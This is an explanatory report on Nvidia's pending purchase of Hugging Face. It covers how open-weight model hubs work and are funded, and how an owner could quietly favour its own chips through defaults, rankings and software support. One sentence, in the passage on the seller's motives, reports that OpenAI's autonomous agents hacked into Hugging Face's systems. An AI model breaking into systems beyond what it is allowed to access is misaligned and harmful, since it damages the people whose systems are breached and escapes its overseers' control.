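# Funding and Governing Open-Weight Model Hubs under Commercial Pressure

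## What a model hub does and who owns the largest one

A model hub is a website where people publish, find and download artificial intelligence models. Hubs matter most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters others can download and run, whether or not the maker also releases the data and code behind them. OpenAI, by contrast, does not release ChatGPT's weights, so users send their questions to the company's servers. Most open-weight models reach their users through a handful of hubs, and by far the largest is Hugging Face. In September 2026 Nvidia, the dominant designer of AI chips, agreed to buy it for $12.93 billion. The sale, still pending in early December 2026, has intensified an older argument about who should own, pay for and police a site that so much of the field depends on.

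### What a publisher uploads

A trained language model or image generator is a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The software that does the arithmetic is small by comparison and mostly standard, so whoever has the weights can run the model, alter it and pass it on. Hugging Face's *Uploading models* describes a simple case with two files, one containing the weights and the other a short configuration file with the settings a program needs to rebuild the model around them.

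Weight files vary widely in size. *Four weeks of open weights* (2026), a survey that draws on Hugging Face's own data, covers fifteen notable releases between 16 June and 14 July 2026, ranging from a voice model with 556 million parameters to a model with 952 billion. At two bytes per parameter, a common way to store them, the voice model takes up about 1.1 gigabytes and the largest model about 1.9 terabytes, more than many laptops can hold. Quantisation, which rounds each number to fewer bits, shrinks the files but somewhat reduces quality. At four bits per parameter, the largest model would still need about 480 gigabytes.

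The model card is a text file stored alongside the weights, and Hugging Face displays it as the model's front page. In *Model Cards*, Hugging Face asks publishers to describe the model, its intended uses, its limitations and biases, how they trained it and on which datasets, and how it scored on tests. The file starts with labels for software to read, such as language, task, licence and parent model. Publishers write all of this themselves, so the card's candour depends on them.

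The licence sets out what users may legally do with the model. Hugging Face lets publishers choose from a list of common licences or link to a custom one. Apache 2.0, a popular licence, allows nearly all uses, including commercial ones. Some companies write their own terms and forbid certain uses. A person can therefore download a model without having the right to sell a product that contains it. This is one reason to call such models "open-weight" and to reserve "open source" for those that come with fuller rights and materials.

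### One model from upload to use

Suppose a university laboratory has trained a Swahili language model with 30 billion parameters, whose weights take up about 60 gigabytes. It first needs a hub to store them. The lab opens a repository, a folder with a version history, so that users can still download an old version after the lab uploads a new one. Hugging Face's *Storage limits* caps any single file at 50 gigabytes and recommends pieces of around 20, so the lab splits its weights into three. With smaller pieces, less progress is lost when a connection drops. They also download faster, because CloudFront, the Amazon service that delivers the files, does not cache very large ones. Public storage is free up to a terabyte, and anyone with more to upload has to ask for a grant or take out a paid plan.

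The hub then has to help people find the model. Visitors filter the catalogue by the task, language and licence labels on each model's card, so a model with the wrong task label won't appear in the searches where it belongs. If the lab built its model by further training someone else's, it can name the original, and Hugging Face links the two pages. Over time, a popular model acquires a family tree of adapted, merged and quantised versions.

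Filtering still leaves a great many models, so the hub also ranks them. Visits and likes push a model up the site's Trending list, according to Hugging Face's *Model(s) Release Checklist*, a guide for publishers. The guide also says that most users discover models elsewhere, through social media, chat channels and newsletters, and it urges publishers to post their links there. Trending therefore mostly amplifies attention a model has already received off the site. The hub still chooses the ranking formula, which is invisible to most of the people whose choices it shapes. The hub also counts downloads. For models that publishers upload with one standard Python tool, the count rises each time a user's program loads the configuration file, so an automated test that reloads a model every hour adds 24 a day.

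Before making its page public, the lab can turn on gating, which requires users to identify themselves, accept terms or get the publisher's approval before downloading the model. The checklist recommends gating for models with commercial restrictions or "dual-use concerns", meaning that the same ability could also be used for harm. The lab can also build a Space, a hosted demo that lets people use the model in a browser, so that a Swahili teacher who doesn't code can try it. Demos need expensive chips, and Hugging Face's *Spaces ZeroGPU* describes a shared pool that lends each demo a chip only while it needs one, free to all users. The pool uses Nvidia chips, and did so before any sale.

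Some users will download the three files and run the model on their own machines. For users without a big enough machine, Hugging Face lists eighteen inference providers, companies that run models on their own hardware and sell access to them. One of the eighteen is Hugging Face's own service. According to Hugging Face's *Inference Providers*, a developer sends a request to Hugging Face, which passes it to a provider that carries the model. Hugging Face adds no markup to the provider's price. Requests go to the fastest available provider unless the developer asks for the cheapest or names a company. If a provider goes down, the system can move the traffic to another.

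Many developers never change that default, so whoever sets it decides which companies get their business. Outsiders can check whether a hub follows the "fastest" rule. A hub could adopt a less neutral rule without changing any model pages, and one of the listed companies, Cerebras, designs chips that compete with Nvidia's.

The hub's last job is moderation, which means deciding which uploads may stay and on what terms. Hugging Face publishes content guidelines and a code of conduct, and it scans files for malware. Scanning matters because an older format for weights, Python's "pickle", can contain code that runs when someone opens the file. The company encourages publishers to use a safer format. Publishers can also mark a model as not suitable for every audience, in which case visitors see a warning that they can click past.

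### Hubs, providers, code hosts and local programs

Several other kinds of service overlap with a hub, but the differences affect which of them could replace one. An inference provider sells computation. Its customers send text and get text back without ever handling the weights. The provider also chooses which models to offer, usually those that enough people will pay to use, whereas a hub will store a model that nobody has yet downloaded. The distinction is less clear in practice. Observer, a New York news outlet, calls the provider Fireworks AI a competitor of Hugging Face, while Hugging Face lists Fireworks among its partners.

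Journalists often compare Hugging Face to GitHub, the code host that Microsoft owns. Both run on Git, the system programmers use to track changes to files, and both let strangers propose corrections to each other's work. But a programmer can read code before using it, while a model can be 60 gigabytes of numbers that nobody can read. Users of a model hub have to rely on the model card, the demo and the test scores instead, so the hub has more influence than a code host over what users believe about the files they download.

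Local programs run models on the user's own computer. Ollama, which a start-up of the same name launched in 2023, is among the best known, and Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* also covers Jan and LM Studio. Ollama has its own model library, but it can also download a model directly from Hugging Face with a single typed command. In its guide to doing this, Hugging Face counted 45,000 public files in a suitable compressed format. People who work this way may depend on the hub every day but rarely see its website.

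Hugging Face competes with other dedicated hubs. Its closest Chinese counterpart is ModelScope, which Alibaba launched in 2022. Alibaba also sells cloud computing and trains Qwen, one of the most popular families of open-weight models. Kaggle, which Google has owned since 2017, is best known for data-science competitions but also hosts datasets and models. Civitai, which began as an independent start-up in 2022, specialises in image-generation models and the small add-on files that teach them a style or a character. Companies that sell their own models and cloud services have therefore owned hubs before, but such ownership is new for Hugging Face, which has served as common ground for nearly everyone else.

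### Hugging Face's size and its owners

Nvidia announced its purchase of Hugging Face on 3 September 2026, and most later accounts repeat the figures that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave then. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) reported that more than 18 million developers, researchers and creators share more than 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and 1 million applications on the platform, and that more than 200,000 companies use it. By his account, Nvidia was already the largest contributor of open models and data, with more than 500 models and more than 250 datasets.

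These are round numbers and they do not all agree. The overview page in Hugging Face's documentation lists over 2 million models, 1.5 million datasets and 1.5 million Spaces, but further down it gives the number of datasets as "over 500k". Hugging Face has probably updated the page piecemeal, so Huang's figures, which have a date, are the better guide. Some news reports called the 200,000 companies enterprise "clients", but Huang wrote only that they use the platform, which a company can do without paying.

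*Hugging Face goes from a 'scrappy' startup named after an emoji* (Forlini, 2026) traces the company to 2016 and three French entrepreneurs living in New York, Clément Delangue, now chief executive, Julien Chaumond and Thomas Wolf. In August 2023, in its last funding round before the sale, the company raised $235 million at a valuation of $4.5 billion. Salesforce, which makes business software, led the round, and six companies that design AI chips also took part: Nvidia, Intel, AMD, Qualcomm, Google and Amazon. With so many competitors holding shares, none of them could easily steer the hub to its own advantage, and Observer reports that Delangue was reluctant to have any single dominant investor.

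He reportedly acted on that reluctance in 2025. According to the *Financial Times*, as relayed by Forlini, Hugging Face turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia that would have valued it at $7 billion. The investment would have made Nvidia the largest minority shareholder, and the founders wanted to keep the platform independent. Delangue has not confirmed the offer. He told reporters in September 2026 that coverage of the company's fundraising can be "quite far from reality".

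As late as June 2026, Delangue told Observer that Hugging Face did not need to raise much money and had paid its own way since 2023. Weeks later, by Huang's account, Delangue approached him about a sale. Delangue says open-source AI had reached a turning point and needed more resources, scale and visibility, and he has set a target of 100 million users. OpenAI's autonomous agents hacked into Hugging Face's systems that summer, and he said the company had to rely on open models to defend itself because closed ones could not do the job. None of this shows that the hub was short of money, and how well its revenue covers its costs is a separate question.

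The exact price was $12,930,300,000, nearly three times the 2023 valuation. The figure appears to be a joke, since the hugging-face emoji is number 129,303 in Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number. Deutscher (2026) points out in *Nvidia confirms $12.9B acquisition of AI hosting platform Hugging Face* that some of the money will go to Nvidia's rivals, since AMD, Intel and Qualcomm were among the investors. They will lose whatever say their shares gave them. The three founders are to join Nvidia.

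Nvidia has promised to keep the platform open to every model builder, cloud and chip, and it expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. In late October the US Justice Department was asking how the deal would affect competition, according to Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. In November Huang, the deal's chief advocate, resigned amid reports about his private life. Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI* still gave the same closing date, and Delangue vowed to carry on whoever led Nvidia. The board reinstated Huang on 23 November, as Orton (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*. The Straits Times' *What are the various US federal and state probes faced by Nvidia*, published after his return, still included the competition review. Until the deal closes, Hugging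 Face belongs to its founders and existing investors.

### Three pressures on a hub

Whoever owns it, a hub that offers free hosting has to pay for the storage that uploads take up and the bandwidth that downloads use. The people who cause most of that expense may never buy anything, and the money has to come from paying customers, investors, a parent company or the public.

Owners and payment firms are a second source of pressure on hubs. An owner that sells chips, cloud services or models can gain from steering users towards them, and can do so quietly through the hub's defaults, rankings and demos. Payment processors, which handle a site's card payments, can refuse to serve a hub whose content they dislike, even though they own no part of it. If a hub depends on subscriptions and small purchases, that threat can influence it as much as an order from its owner.

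Governments and critics also make conflicting demands. Some want hubs to remove models that produce sexual images of real people or no longer refuse harmful requests, and to check who downloads the most capable ones. Others fear that such controls would end open access. Stricter policing also costs money, so hubs would need a way to fund it.

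## The case that a commercial owner can keep a hub open

Supporters of the Hugging Face sale think a chipmaker is unusually well placed to pay for a free hub, because it earns money when people run models, no matter who made them. They argue that self-interest would keep Nvidia from charging for the hub or driving rivals off it, because doing either would lose the company money.

### What the buyer and the seller say

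Delangue explained the sale in a post on X, which Mint's *'Aim to Empower 100 million AI builders'* reproduced. He wrote that open models had shown they could complement and even replace closed services, but that to do so at a larger scale, open-source AI "needs more compute, more support, more collaboration and more visibility", so he went to Huang to get them. On a press call covered in Fierce Network's *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face in $12.9B AI infrastructure deal*, he added that Nvidia's backing would let Hugging Face plan ten years ahead. Asked about competition law, he replied that the sale would spread power more widely. In his view, companies with closed models hold too much of it now, and a stronger open alternative would give them some competition.

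In his announcement, Huang offered Nvidia's infrastructure and engineers to make the platform safer, more reliable and better at evaluating models. He had given a plainer reason on Nvidia's earnings call a week earlier, when he told analysts that use of open and closed models was soaring and that both were "simultaneously driving our sales", according to Observer. On the press call, Justin Boitano, Nvidia's vice president of enterprise AI, tied that interest to neutrality, saying the community will grow only if developers trust the hub and can run their models anywhere, "so we are incentivized and motivated to keep this open and neutral".

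Analysts who expect users to gain mostly cite funding. Kerravala (2026), in *Nvidia's Hugging Face deal is a bet on open models*, put Hugging Face's yearly revenue at roughly $150 million and called running the world's main store of open models on so little a structural problem. Companies want security scanning, quality tests and records of a model's origin before they deploy an open model, and all of these cost money. Melissa Otto of S&P Global similarly said in Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* that the hub probably needed "deeper pockets" to grow.

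Jason Andersen of the research firm Moor Insights was less sure, and wondered how Nvidia would make a business out of other people's models and datasets. His question is more pressing because the price was about 86 times Hugging Face's revenue, as Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn*, and the hub's own income cannot explain it. Supporters answer that Nvidia can make its money elsewhere.

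### Why a chipmaker might pay for a free hub

Economists call one product a complement of another when its use raises demand for the other. In 1900 the French tyre maker Michelin began giving motorists a free guide to garages and hotels, because people who drove more wore out more tyres. Models and chips are also complements, since a model needs a chip to run on and few people would buy an AI chip if they had no model to run.

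A hub becomes more useful as it grows, because more models attract more users, who in turn attract more publishers. Free access and a full catalogue attract both groups. More people then find a model worth running, and many of them buy Nvidia chips or rent them from a cloud company. Nvidia can therefore profit from a hub even if the hub never does. If Nvidia shut out models built for AMD's chips, it would drive away publishers, and some of its own customers would follow them. Michael Monaghan, a partner at the investment firm Founder ETFs, told Axios that keeping the hub open to all chips "preserves its neutrality and retains the developers".

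Jed Ellerbroek, a portfolio manager at Argent Capital Management, sees a defensive motive as well. He estimates that seven companies (Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta, SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI) supply about 70% of Nvidia's revenue, and several of them are developing their own chips. Nvidia wants more customers and less dependence on these seven. Free models put pressure on the prices of closed ones, and Ellerbroek argues that if customers pay less for models and cloud services, more of the industry's profit will go to chipmakers.

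### How much extra business would be enough

An owner should fund the hub if the profit on the extra hardware sales it brings exceeds the hub's cost. If R is yearly hardware revenue, m the profit margin and C the hub's yearly cost, sales must rise by a fraction of at least C / (R × m) to cover that cost.

Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, an annual rate of about $430 billion. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, was 74.8%. Nvidia forecasts a margin of 71% to 72% for the next quarter (Mint, *Nvidia Q3 results FY27*, 2026), so assuming 70% is slightly cautious.

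The hub's cost of $200 million a year is an assumption. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face had said it was nearing profitability, which suggests that its costs are not far above its estimated revenue of $150 million. The $200 million also does not subtract that revenue, which would pay for much of the hub, so it overstates what Nvidia would have to contribute.

With these inputs, Nvidia needs about $286 million in extra sales a year, an increase of 0.066%. It currently sells that much in about six hours. The table shows how the extra sales needed change under different assumptions.

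| Case | Yearly revenue | Margin | Yearly cost | Rise in sales needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | $430 billion | 70% | $200 million | 0.07% |
| Only customers outside the largest clouds buy more | $190 billion | 70% | $200 million | 0.15% |
| Revenue halves and the margin drops to 50% | $215 billion | 50% | $200 million | 0.19% |
| Costs grow in step with users, from 18 million to 100 million | $430 billion | 70% | $1.1 billion | 0.37% |
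| Nvidia also wants a 10% yearly return on the purchase price | $430 billion | 70% | $1.5 billion | 0.50% |
| A chipmaker one-hundredth of Nvidia's size owns the hub | $4.3 billion | 70% | $200 million | 6.6% |

Once Nvidia has paid for the hub, it can't recover the money by neglecting the site, so its decision to keep funding it should depend more on the running costs than on the purchase price. But managers do not always reason this way, and if they expect the hub to earn back $12.93 billion, they will look for more ways to make money from it.

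The threshold is low, but Nvidia may still not meet it. The sales that count are those Nvidia would lose if it stopped funding the hub, and Huang's announcement contains no estimate of them. Some users would download the same files elsewhere and buy the same chips. But the supporters' case requires only a very small effect, and it would be surprising if a site with 18 million users had none.

### Whether the extra demand reaches Nvidia

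Open models might also reduce the need for chips. Much of their appeal is that a small, cheap model can do work that companies now pay to run on a large one. Lin Qiao, the head of Fireworks AI, told Observer, "We don't need to drive a Ferrari to go grocery shopping." A customer who switches to a smaller model uses less computing for each task, so Nvidia gains only if lower prices lead people to run models much more.

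On Nvidia's earnings call of 17 November, finance chief Colette Kress cited a 35-fold rise in a year in the text that models process each week on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models (IT168, *英伟达最新表态：黄仁勋辞职后，开源AI的策略不变*, 2026). Growth on that scale suggests a lot of new use, although some of the traffic surely moved there from other services.

The case also depends on Nvidia's large market share, because rivals collect part of any benefit from a neutral hub. A small chipmaker would pay the whole cost of the hub while most of the new sales went to others. The sums above assume that new users choose Nvidia's chips about as often as existing buyers do. If Nvidia's share halved while the market stayed the same size, the required rise would double to 0.13%, which is still very small.

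Nvidia cannot count on selling chips to some of the hub's users. Its forecast assumes no revenue from data-centre computing chips in China, whose developers publish many of the most popular open models. Google and Amazon can run open models on chips they design themselves.

Yet Nvidia could gain from open models even if total demand stayed flat. Infobae's *La salida de Jensen Huang de Nvidia pone en duda el apoyo* (2026), drawing on TechCrunch, explains that Google and OpenAI are developing their own chips, so Nvidia benefits when more companies and governments need hardware to train their own models. Its customer base seems to be widening. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports that quarterly sales to the largest cloud companies rose 71% in a year to $60.1 billion, while data-centre sales to everyone else rose 195% to $47.5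 billion. The second figure overstates how much the customer base has widened, because it includes specialist AI clouds, which can rent their chips to the same few large laboratories.

This gives a commercial owner more reason to fund the hub than to run it neutrally. Nvidia could keep the whole catalogue free and still set defaults that favour its own chips, and critics mainly worry that steering users this way would be even more profitable than staying neutral.

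### A new leader or a slump

Huang has defended open models even when it annoyed his customers. In July 2026 he told Axios that American companies should be free to use excellent Chinese ones. Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026) called this a direct challenge to the US laboratories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, that were lobbying Washington to shut those models out. A successor might worry more about offending such large customers. When Huang resigned in November, the researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that Huang's departure would be very bad for open models in the United States.

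Huang's resignation tested the argument. On the 17 November call, Nvidia's chair said the board did not then intend to reinstate him, as Mint reported. Kress, the interim chief executive, said on the same call that Nvidia remained committed to open models and still intended to expand Hugging Face. The company's market value had by then fallen about $2 trillion from its early October high, according to Interaksyon's *Nvidia chair dismisses idea of rehiring Huang and vows fast search* (2026). Nvidia's stated plans for the hub did not change after the resignation or the fall in value, though an interim chief executive had little reason to reopen a signed deal in her first week.

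Nvidia's financial commitments and regulatory filings also bind a successor to some extent. The investment firm Galaxy found that one filing includes a commitment of $26 billion over five years to open models. That averages $5.2 billion a year, compared with an assumed $200 million a year for a hub. Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026) traces three of Huang's four promises about the hub, including continued support for other chipmakers' hardware, to another filing. The fourth, that nobody will need Nvidia's chips to use the hub, rests on Huang's word.

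A slump in chip sales would be a harder test of the argument than a change of leader. Even if revenue halved and the margin fell to 50%, the required rise in chip sales would be only 0.19%. Nvidia might also value extra customers more in a slump. It can now sell every chip it can get made, so new demand mostly lengthens the queue. But it has committed to $390 billion of supplies and manufacturing capacity, up from $119 billion two quarters earlier, and would have to pay for much of that even if demand fell. Each additional sale would then add nearly its full price to profit. However, companies short of cash often cut spending whose benefits are hard to measure, and a hub's effect on chip sales is especially hard to measure.

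One episode suggests that Nvidia does not always follow this logic, even in good times. Nvidia bought the start-up LeptonAI in April 2025 and, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, promised to release the start-up's core platform as open source by 2026. Open Source For You's *Caffe Creator Quits NVIDIA Over Open Source Dispute* reports, citing SemiAnalysis, that Nvidia dropped the plan and that this led Yangqing Jia, who created the AI software Caffe, to leave. Free software that helps people use AI chips also complements those chips, so if the report is right, Nvidia saw a stronger reason to keep this software to itself.

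### What changed for Delangue

In 2025, Delangue turned down a much smaller investment from Nvidia, reportedly to keep the platform independent. The $500 million would have bought only about 7% of Hugging Face. HotHardware's *It's Official* quotes his view that the "concentration of power is the biggest risk in AI" and asks what changed.

In Observer's *Why Hugging Face CEO Clément Delangue Turned Down Half a Billion Dollars*, Delangue admitted that his early forecasts for open models had been "a little bit too ambitious and too early". He thought their prospects had since improved because of strong Chinese models and the fast-growing revenue of inference providers. By September, OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing huge stock market listings, and he felt he had to "double down" on the open side. He now thinks the dangerous concentration is in closed services, and he sees Nvidia as a counterweight.

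That is a reasonable view of power across the industry. But his objection in 2025 was about power over Hugging Face, and selling the whole company makes that problem worse. His main answer is that Nvidia has committed to keep the platform "open, independent and compute agnostic". Under the complement argument, Nvidia has a motive to keep it open and compute agnostic, but a wholly owned subsidiary is not independent in the sense he meant in 2025.

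Huang gave CNBC a more personal explanation, saying Delangue was ready for his "next chapter" and had other interests, although Delangue wrote that the founders and their team were all staying. Deutscher notes that Salesforce reportedly tried to buy Hugging Face before Nvidia did. Salesforce sells no chips, so it would have had far less to gain from people running free models on their own machines.

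## The case that an owner will tilt the hub towards its own products

Critics of the sale mostly think Nvidia could keep every model, cloud and chip on Hugging Face and still win business through settings that people rarely change. Huang promised that "Nvidia compute will not be required to build on or deploy through Hugging Face" (The Indian Express, *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion*, 2026). Nvidia could keep that promise and still tilt the site toward its own products. Jon Peddie Research, an analyst firm, argues that it only needs to make its own route through the platform very smooth. If developers can find a model, test it, tune it for Nvidia's chips and deploy it with Nvidia's software in a few clicks, few will take the routes for AMD and Intel, even if those stay open.

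Economists call it self-preferencing when an owner gives its own products better placement, defaults or support. It can lead to foreclosure, in which a company uses its control of one market to shut rivals out of another. Observer's *Nvidia Didn’t Buy Hugging Face for the Models* (2026) lists what a hub's owner can influence without forbidding anything, including which models become the usual choice, which deployments take one click and which optimisations come out first.

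### Search, routing and one-click deployment

Nvidia has published more than 500 models on the hub, so it competes in the hub's rankings as well as in chips. Qazinform's *Download AI models before it's too late* reports that Tim Cadenbach, a technology blogger, worries that Nvidia might gradually make its own products more visible in search results. This wouldn't require anyone to move models up the list by hand. For example, the hub could rank models higher if they have passed a new safety test, and Nvidia's models could be the first to take it. Each such change would be easy to defend, and a publisher whose model fell from third place to twelfth could hardly tell whether the cause was a new formula or a temporary drop in popularity. The effect would be largest for newcomers and smallest for famous models, which people look up by name.

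The choice of a default inference provider has a longer public record. In April 2025 a developer who posts as hanouticelina proposed a change to one of Hugging Face's software libraries and explained that, until then, the library had sent requests to Hugging Face's own service unless the user named another. The replacement rule, as an older version of Hugging Face's *Inference Providers documentation* describes it, picked the first available provider in the user's order of preference. The present rule, which favours the fastest provider, came later. Even without a parent company, Hugging Face has changed the rule at least twice in under two years, and its original rule favoured its own product. That rule was probably left over from before Hugging Face had partners, but few users would have noticed it, whatever the reason.

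The current rule suits companies such as Cerebras that build their chips for speed. A new owner could replace "fastest" with "most reliable" or "best value" and choose a measure on which providers with Nvidia chips do well. Nvidia might not need to change the rule, though, because it struck a deal in 2025 to license technology from Groq, another maker of very fast chips, and hire its engineers. Justice Department officials have since asked about Nvidia's sales of Groq processors, according to *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, a Reuters story published by NDTV. If providers that use those processors become the fastest, the existing rule will send more traffic to Nvidia's hardware. Cerebras would lose the same business as if the rule had changed, though nobody could fairly call the rule biased.

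An owner could also steer people through model pages. Many have a widget, a small box for trying the model, and ready-made code for running it. According to Hugging Face's *Hub Integration*, the user's list of preferred providers determines which provider both use. The hub sets the order for people who have never changed that list, so an owner could put its favourites at the top. A model gets a working widget only if at least one listed provider serves it, so the hub's choice of providers also affects which models people can try there. To join, a provider has to add code to Hugging Face's libraries and submit a page for its documentation, and a slow review could delay it.

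In 2023 Hugging Face and Nvidia agreed to offer DGX Cloud, Nvidia's rented supercomputing service, inside the Hugging Face platform (CIO Influence, *NVIDIA and Hugging Face to Connect Millions of Developers*). Shortly before the sale, Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face's paid hosting already runs on Nvidia chips and that the purchase would take Nvidia back into cloud computing, a business it had reportedly scaled back a year earlier. The analyst Nick Patience (2026), in *NVIDIA Nears $12.9B Deal for Hugging Face, Escalating AI Ecosystem Strategy*, sees the hub as an easy outlet for computing capacity Nvidia has already committed to. If he is right, Nvidia would have a reason to favour its own cloud even over partners who buy its chips.

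### Software, data and hosting

A chip can run a model only after someone has written code that translates the model's operations for that chip. Hugging Face's libraries do much of this work for developers, so delays there can hurt a rival chipmaker. Last summer, fifteen notable open-weight models came out in four weeks. At that pace, if Nvidia's chips could run every new model on its release day and AMD's only a month later, AMD's customers would always be about fifteen models behind. Hugging Face could still truthfully say it supported AMD. SiliconANGLE reports that some analysts and developers fear this kind of gradual neglect.

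Nvidia's purchase of SchedMD in December 2025 raised the same fear. SchedMD develops Slurm, an open-source program that shares out work on supercomputers. In an InfoWorld article summarised by daily.dev, analysts warned that Nvidia could favour its own hardware by choosing what to build first and when to support rivals' hardware. They pointed to Bright Computing, an earlier acquisition whose software became optimised for Nvidia's hardware. Slurm's licence lets anyone copy the code and develop it separately, but Nvidia now employs most of the leading Slurm developers. Hugging Face's libraries are also open source, and its team would also join Nvidia.

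The hub's operator can also see which accounts download each model, while the public sees only how often it is downloaded. Axios expects this to show Nvidia which models and datasets its customers are using, and Gartner's *NVIDIA's Hugging Face Acquisition Bets on Open Weights* (2026) advises companies to plan for their "pull data", the record of what they download, to become Nvidia's asset. Rival chipmakers are especially exposed because, as The Indian Express notes, they test and optimise on Hugging Face too. If Nvidia's sales staff could see which companies had begun to download versions of a model made for AMD's chips, they would know which companies to approach.

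Private uploads are even more sensitive. A laboratory can store a model on the hub before announcing it, and a company that runs a server can generally read any files the customer hasn't encrypted. An owner with that access could learn the design of a competitor's next model and tune its own software early. Whether Nvidia's staff would have that access depends on internal rules, which outsiders cannot check by looking at the site.

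Hosting also gives an owner some discretion. The hub could approve some publishers' storage grants faster, speed up downloads of their files, or give their demos more free computing time. The chips in its pool for free demos are already Nvidia's. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia acquires Hugging Face for $12.93 billion* predicts that even more of the platform will rely on Nvidia's infrastructure after the sale, so a model that runs best on AMD's chips might never perform at its best there.

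### Ability, incentive and effect

A merger is "vertical" when it joins companies at different stages of a supply chain, such as a chipmaker and a site that distributes the models its chips run. The usual test is whether the merged company could put rivals at a disadvantage, would profit from doing so, and would harm competition as a result, for example by raising prices or reducing choice. The UK's competition authority warned of this kind of harm in 2024, saying that powerful companies could "distort choice" in AI services and restrict competition in deployment, according to *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power* (Kirkwood, 2025).

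Nvidia could clearly use the means described above. Programs that use Hugging Face's main library also fetch models from Hugging Face unless someone changes the address, and noze's *NVIDIA acquires Hugging Face* reports that this address is written into the code as a constant. It is less clear how many chip sales the hub could influence. Hugging Face's *OVHcloud* page shows 614,823 requests a month for the French provider, or about one every four seconds, which a modest server could probably handle. Other providers may be far busier. But if that figure is roughly typical, the default matters less for the computing it directs today than for the habits developers form before their companies buy in bulk.

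The possible profit from steering users towards the owner's products is large compared with the hub's revenue. If steering raised Nvidia's chip sales by 1%, it would add about $3 billion a year in profit, assuming yearly sales of about $430 billion and a 70% margin. That is twenty times Hugging Face's yearly revenue. The biggest buyers negotiate directly with chipmakers and are unlikely to choose hardware from a menu on a website. If steering worked only on customers outside the largest clouds, who spend about $190 billion a year, a 1% increase would still add $1.3 billion in profit, or nine times the hub's revenue.

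Nvidia would have to weigh this gain against the sales it lost by driving users away. Let s be the gain in chip sales from steering and g the sales that exist only because of the hub, both as shares of Nvidia's sales. Let l be the fraction of those hub-dependent sales that Nvidia loses when users leave in protest. Steering is profitable if s > l × g. The profit margin applies to both sides, so it cancels out.

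If the hub generates 1% of Nvidia's sales and a tilt loses a tenth of those sales, Nvidia loses 0.1% of its total sales, or about $300 million in profit. A tilt that increases total sales by 0.2% would gain twice what it loses. If a blatant tilt loses half of the hub's contribution, it has to win more than 0.5% to be worthwhile. Nvidia therefore has a strong incentive to avoid a visible tilt, but a much weaker one to avoid a quiet one. Many users who left the hub would still buy Nvidia's chips, which would reduce the loss further.

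This calculation shows a weakness in the complement argument, which needs the hub to raise Nvidia's chip sales by only about 0.07%. If the hub contributed that little, Nvidia could lose every user and still gain from a tilt that raised chip sales by 0.1%. Nvidia has a strong reason to protect the hub's neutrality only if the hub brings in a lot of business, and how much it brings in is unknown.

The chip shortage limits Nvidia's temptation to favor its own products on the hub for now, but the temptation will grow if supply catches up or rivals take more of the market. Business Standard's *The $13 billion Hugging Face deal would crown Nvidia king of AI* reports that early tests of Jalapeño, a chip OpenAI designed for itself, suggest it could outperform some of Nvidia's most advanced chips. If Nvidia ran the hub neutrally for the first year or two after the sale, that would therefore be weak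 evidence about how it would behave later.

Harm to competition is the hardest part to establish. AMD has billion-dollar deals with AI laboratories and cloud companies, and a tilted hub would barely affect those deals. Chip start-ups that need developers to try their products would suffer more, as would smaller companies choosing their first AI hardware. Over several years, fewer of those start-ups might survive, leaving buyers with less choice. The Justice Department is asking whether Nvidia could use the hub to harm rivals, but such slow damage is hard to prove before it happens.

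### Would users and rivals stop it?

Many analysts doubt that Nvidia would take the risk. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia told CIO Dive that keeping the community as open as possible is in Nvidia's interest, and compared the purchase with Microsoft's of GitHub. That interest is a good reason to expect fair treatment of Qwen or DeepSeek, but a much weaker reason to expect fair treatment of AMD, because Nvidia cares a great deal about whose chips people use, even if it may not care whose models they run.

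Hugging Face also has a good record and has long maintained libraries for AMD's and Intel's hardware. But it built that record while AMD and Intel were among its shareholders and no chipmaker controlled it. Delangue intends to preserve the old arrangement, and Taha (2026), in *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face in $12.93 billion deal*, quotes his plan for an "independently neutral platform within the Nvidia team". His staff could keep setting the defaults only as long as Nvidia allowed it.

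Charlie Dai of the research firm Forrester said in ITPro's *Nvidia's Hugging Face acquisition could pose a big threat to hyperscalers* that rivals might respond by putting more money into independent model repositories. Google and Alibaba already own hubs, and large chipmakers could afford to back another. It is less certain that ordinary users would follow, since switching hubs takes effort.

The hub could also become less neutral without any action from Nvidia if rivals left. The Indian Express draws a parallel with Cursor, a coding tool. SpaceX bought Cursor's parent company for $60 billion, and OpenAI then said it would withdraw its models from Cursor in November 2026 because it could not be sure that the new owner would honour its contract. If AMD or Intel became equally wary and moved their testing elsewhere, Hugging Face would gradually come to work best with Nvidia's chips.

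### Signs of a tilt

Outsiders can test the routing rule fairly cheaply. Hugging Face lets users name a provider, so an auditor could time each one on the same questions, then resend the questions without naming a provider and record where they go. If they regularly go to a slower provider, the hub is not following its rule. Hugging Face publishes providers' prices and speeds where it has them, but an auditor should take separate timings, because a hub could measure speed in a way that suits its owner. The auditor could also use the monthly request counts on providers' pages to check whether a company's share was falling while its speed was not.

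Rankings are harder to check because popularity has many causes. Nvidia's models get far more attention than most, so some belong in the top hundred even though Nvidia has only about one in 6,000 of the hub's models. A fair audit would compare them with other publishers' models that have similar numbers of likes and downloads, and check whether the gap in ranking widens after the sale.

For software, the best measure is the number of days between a model's release and working support on each make of chip, which anyone can count because Hugging Face develops its libraries in public. An auditor should separately count how long code from AMD or Intel waits for approval, since some delays will be the chipmaker's own fault. Hugging Face's *Hub API* also lets anyone list the models that each provider serves, which would show whether some providers were falling behind.

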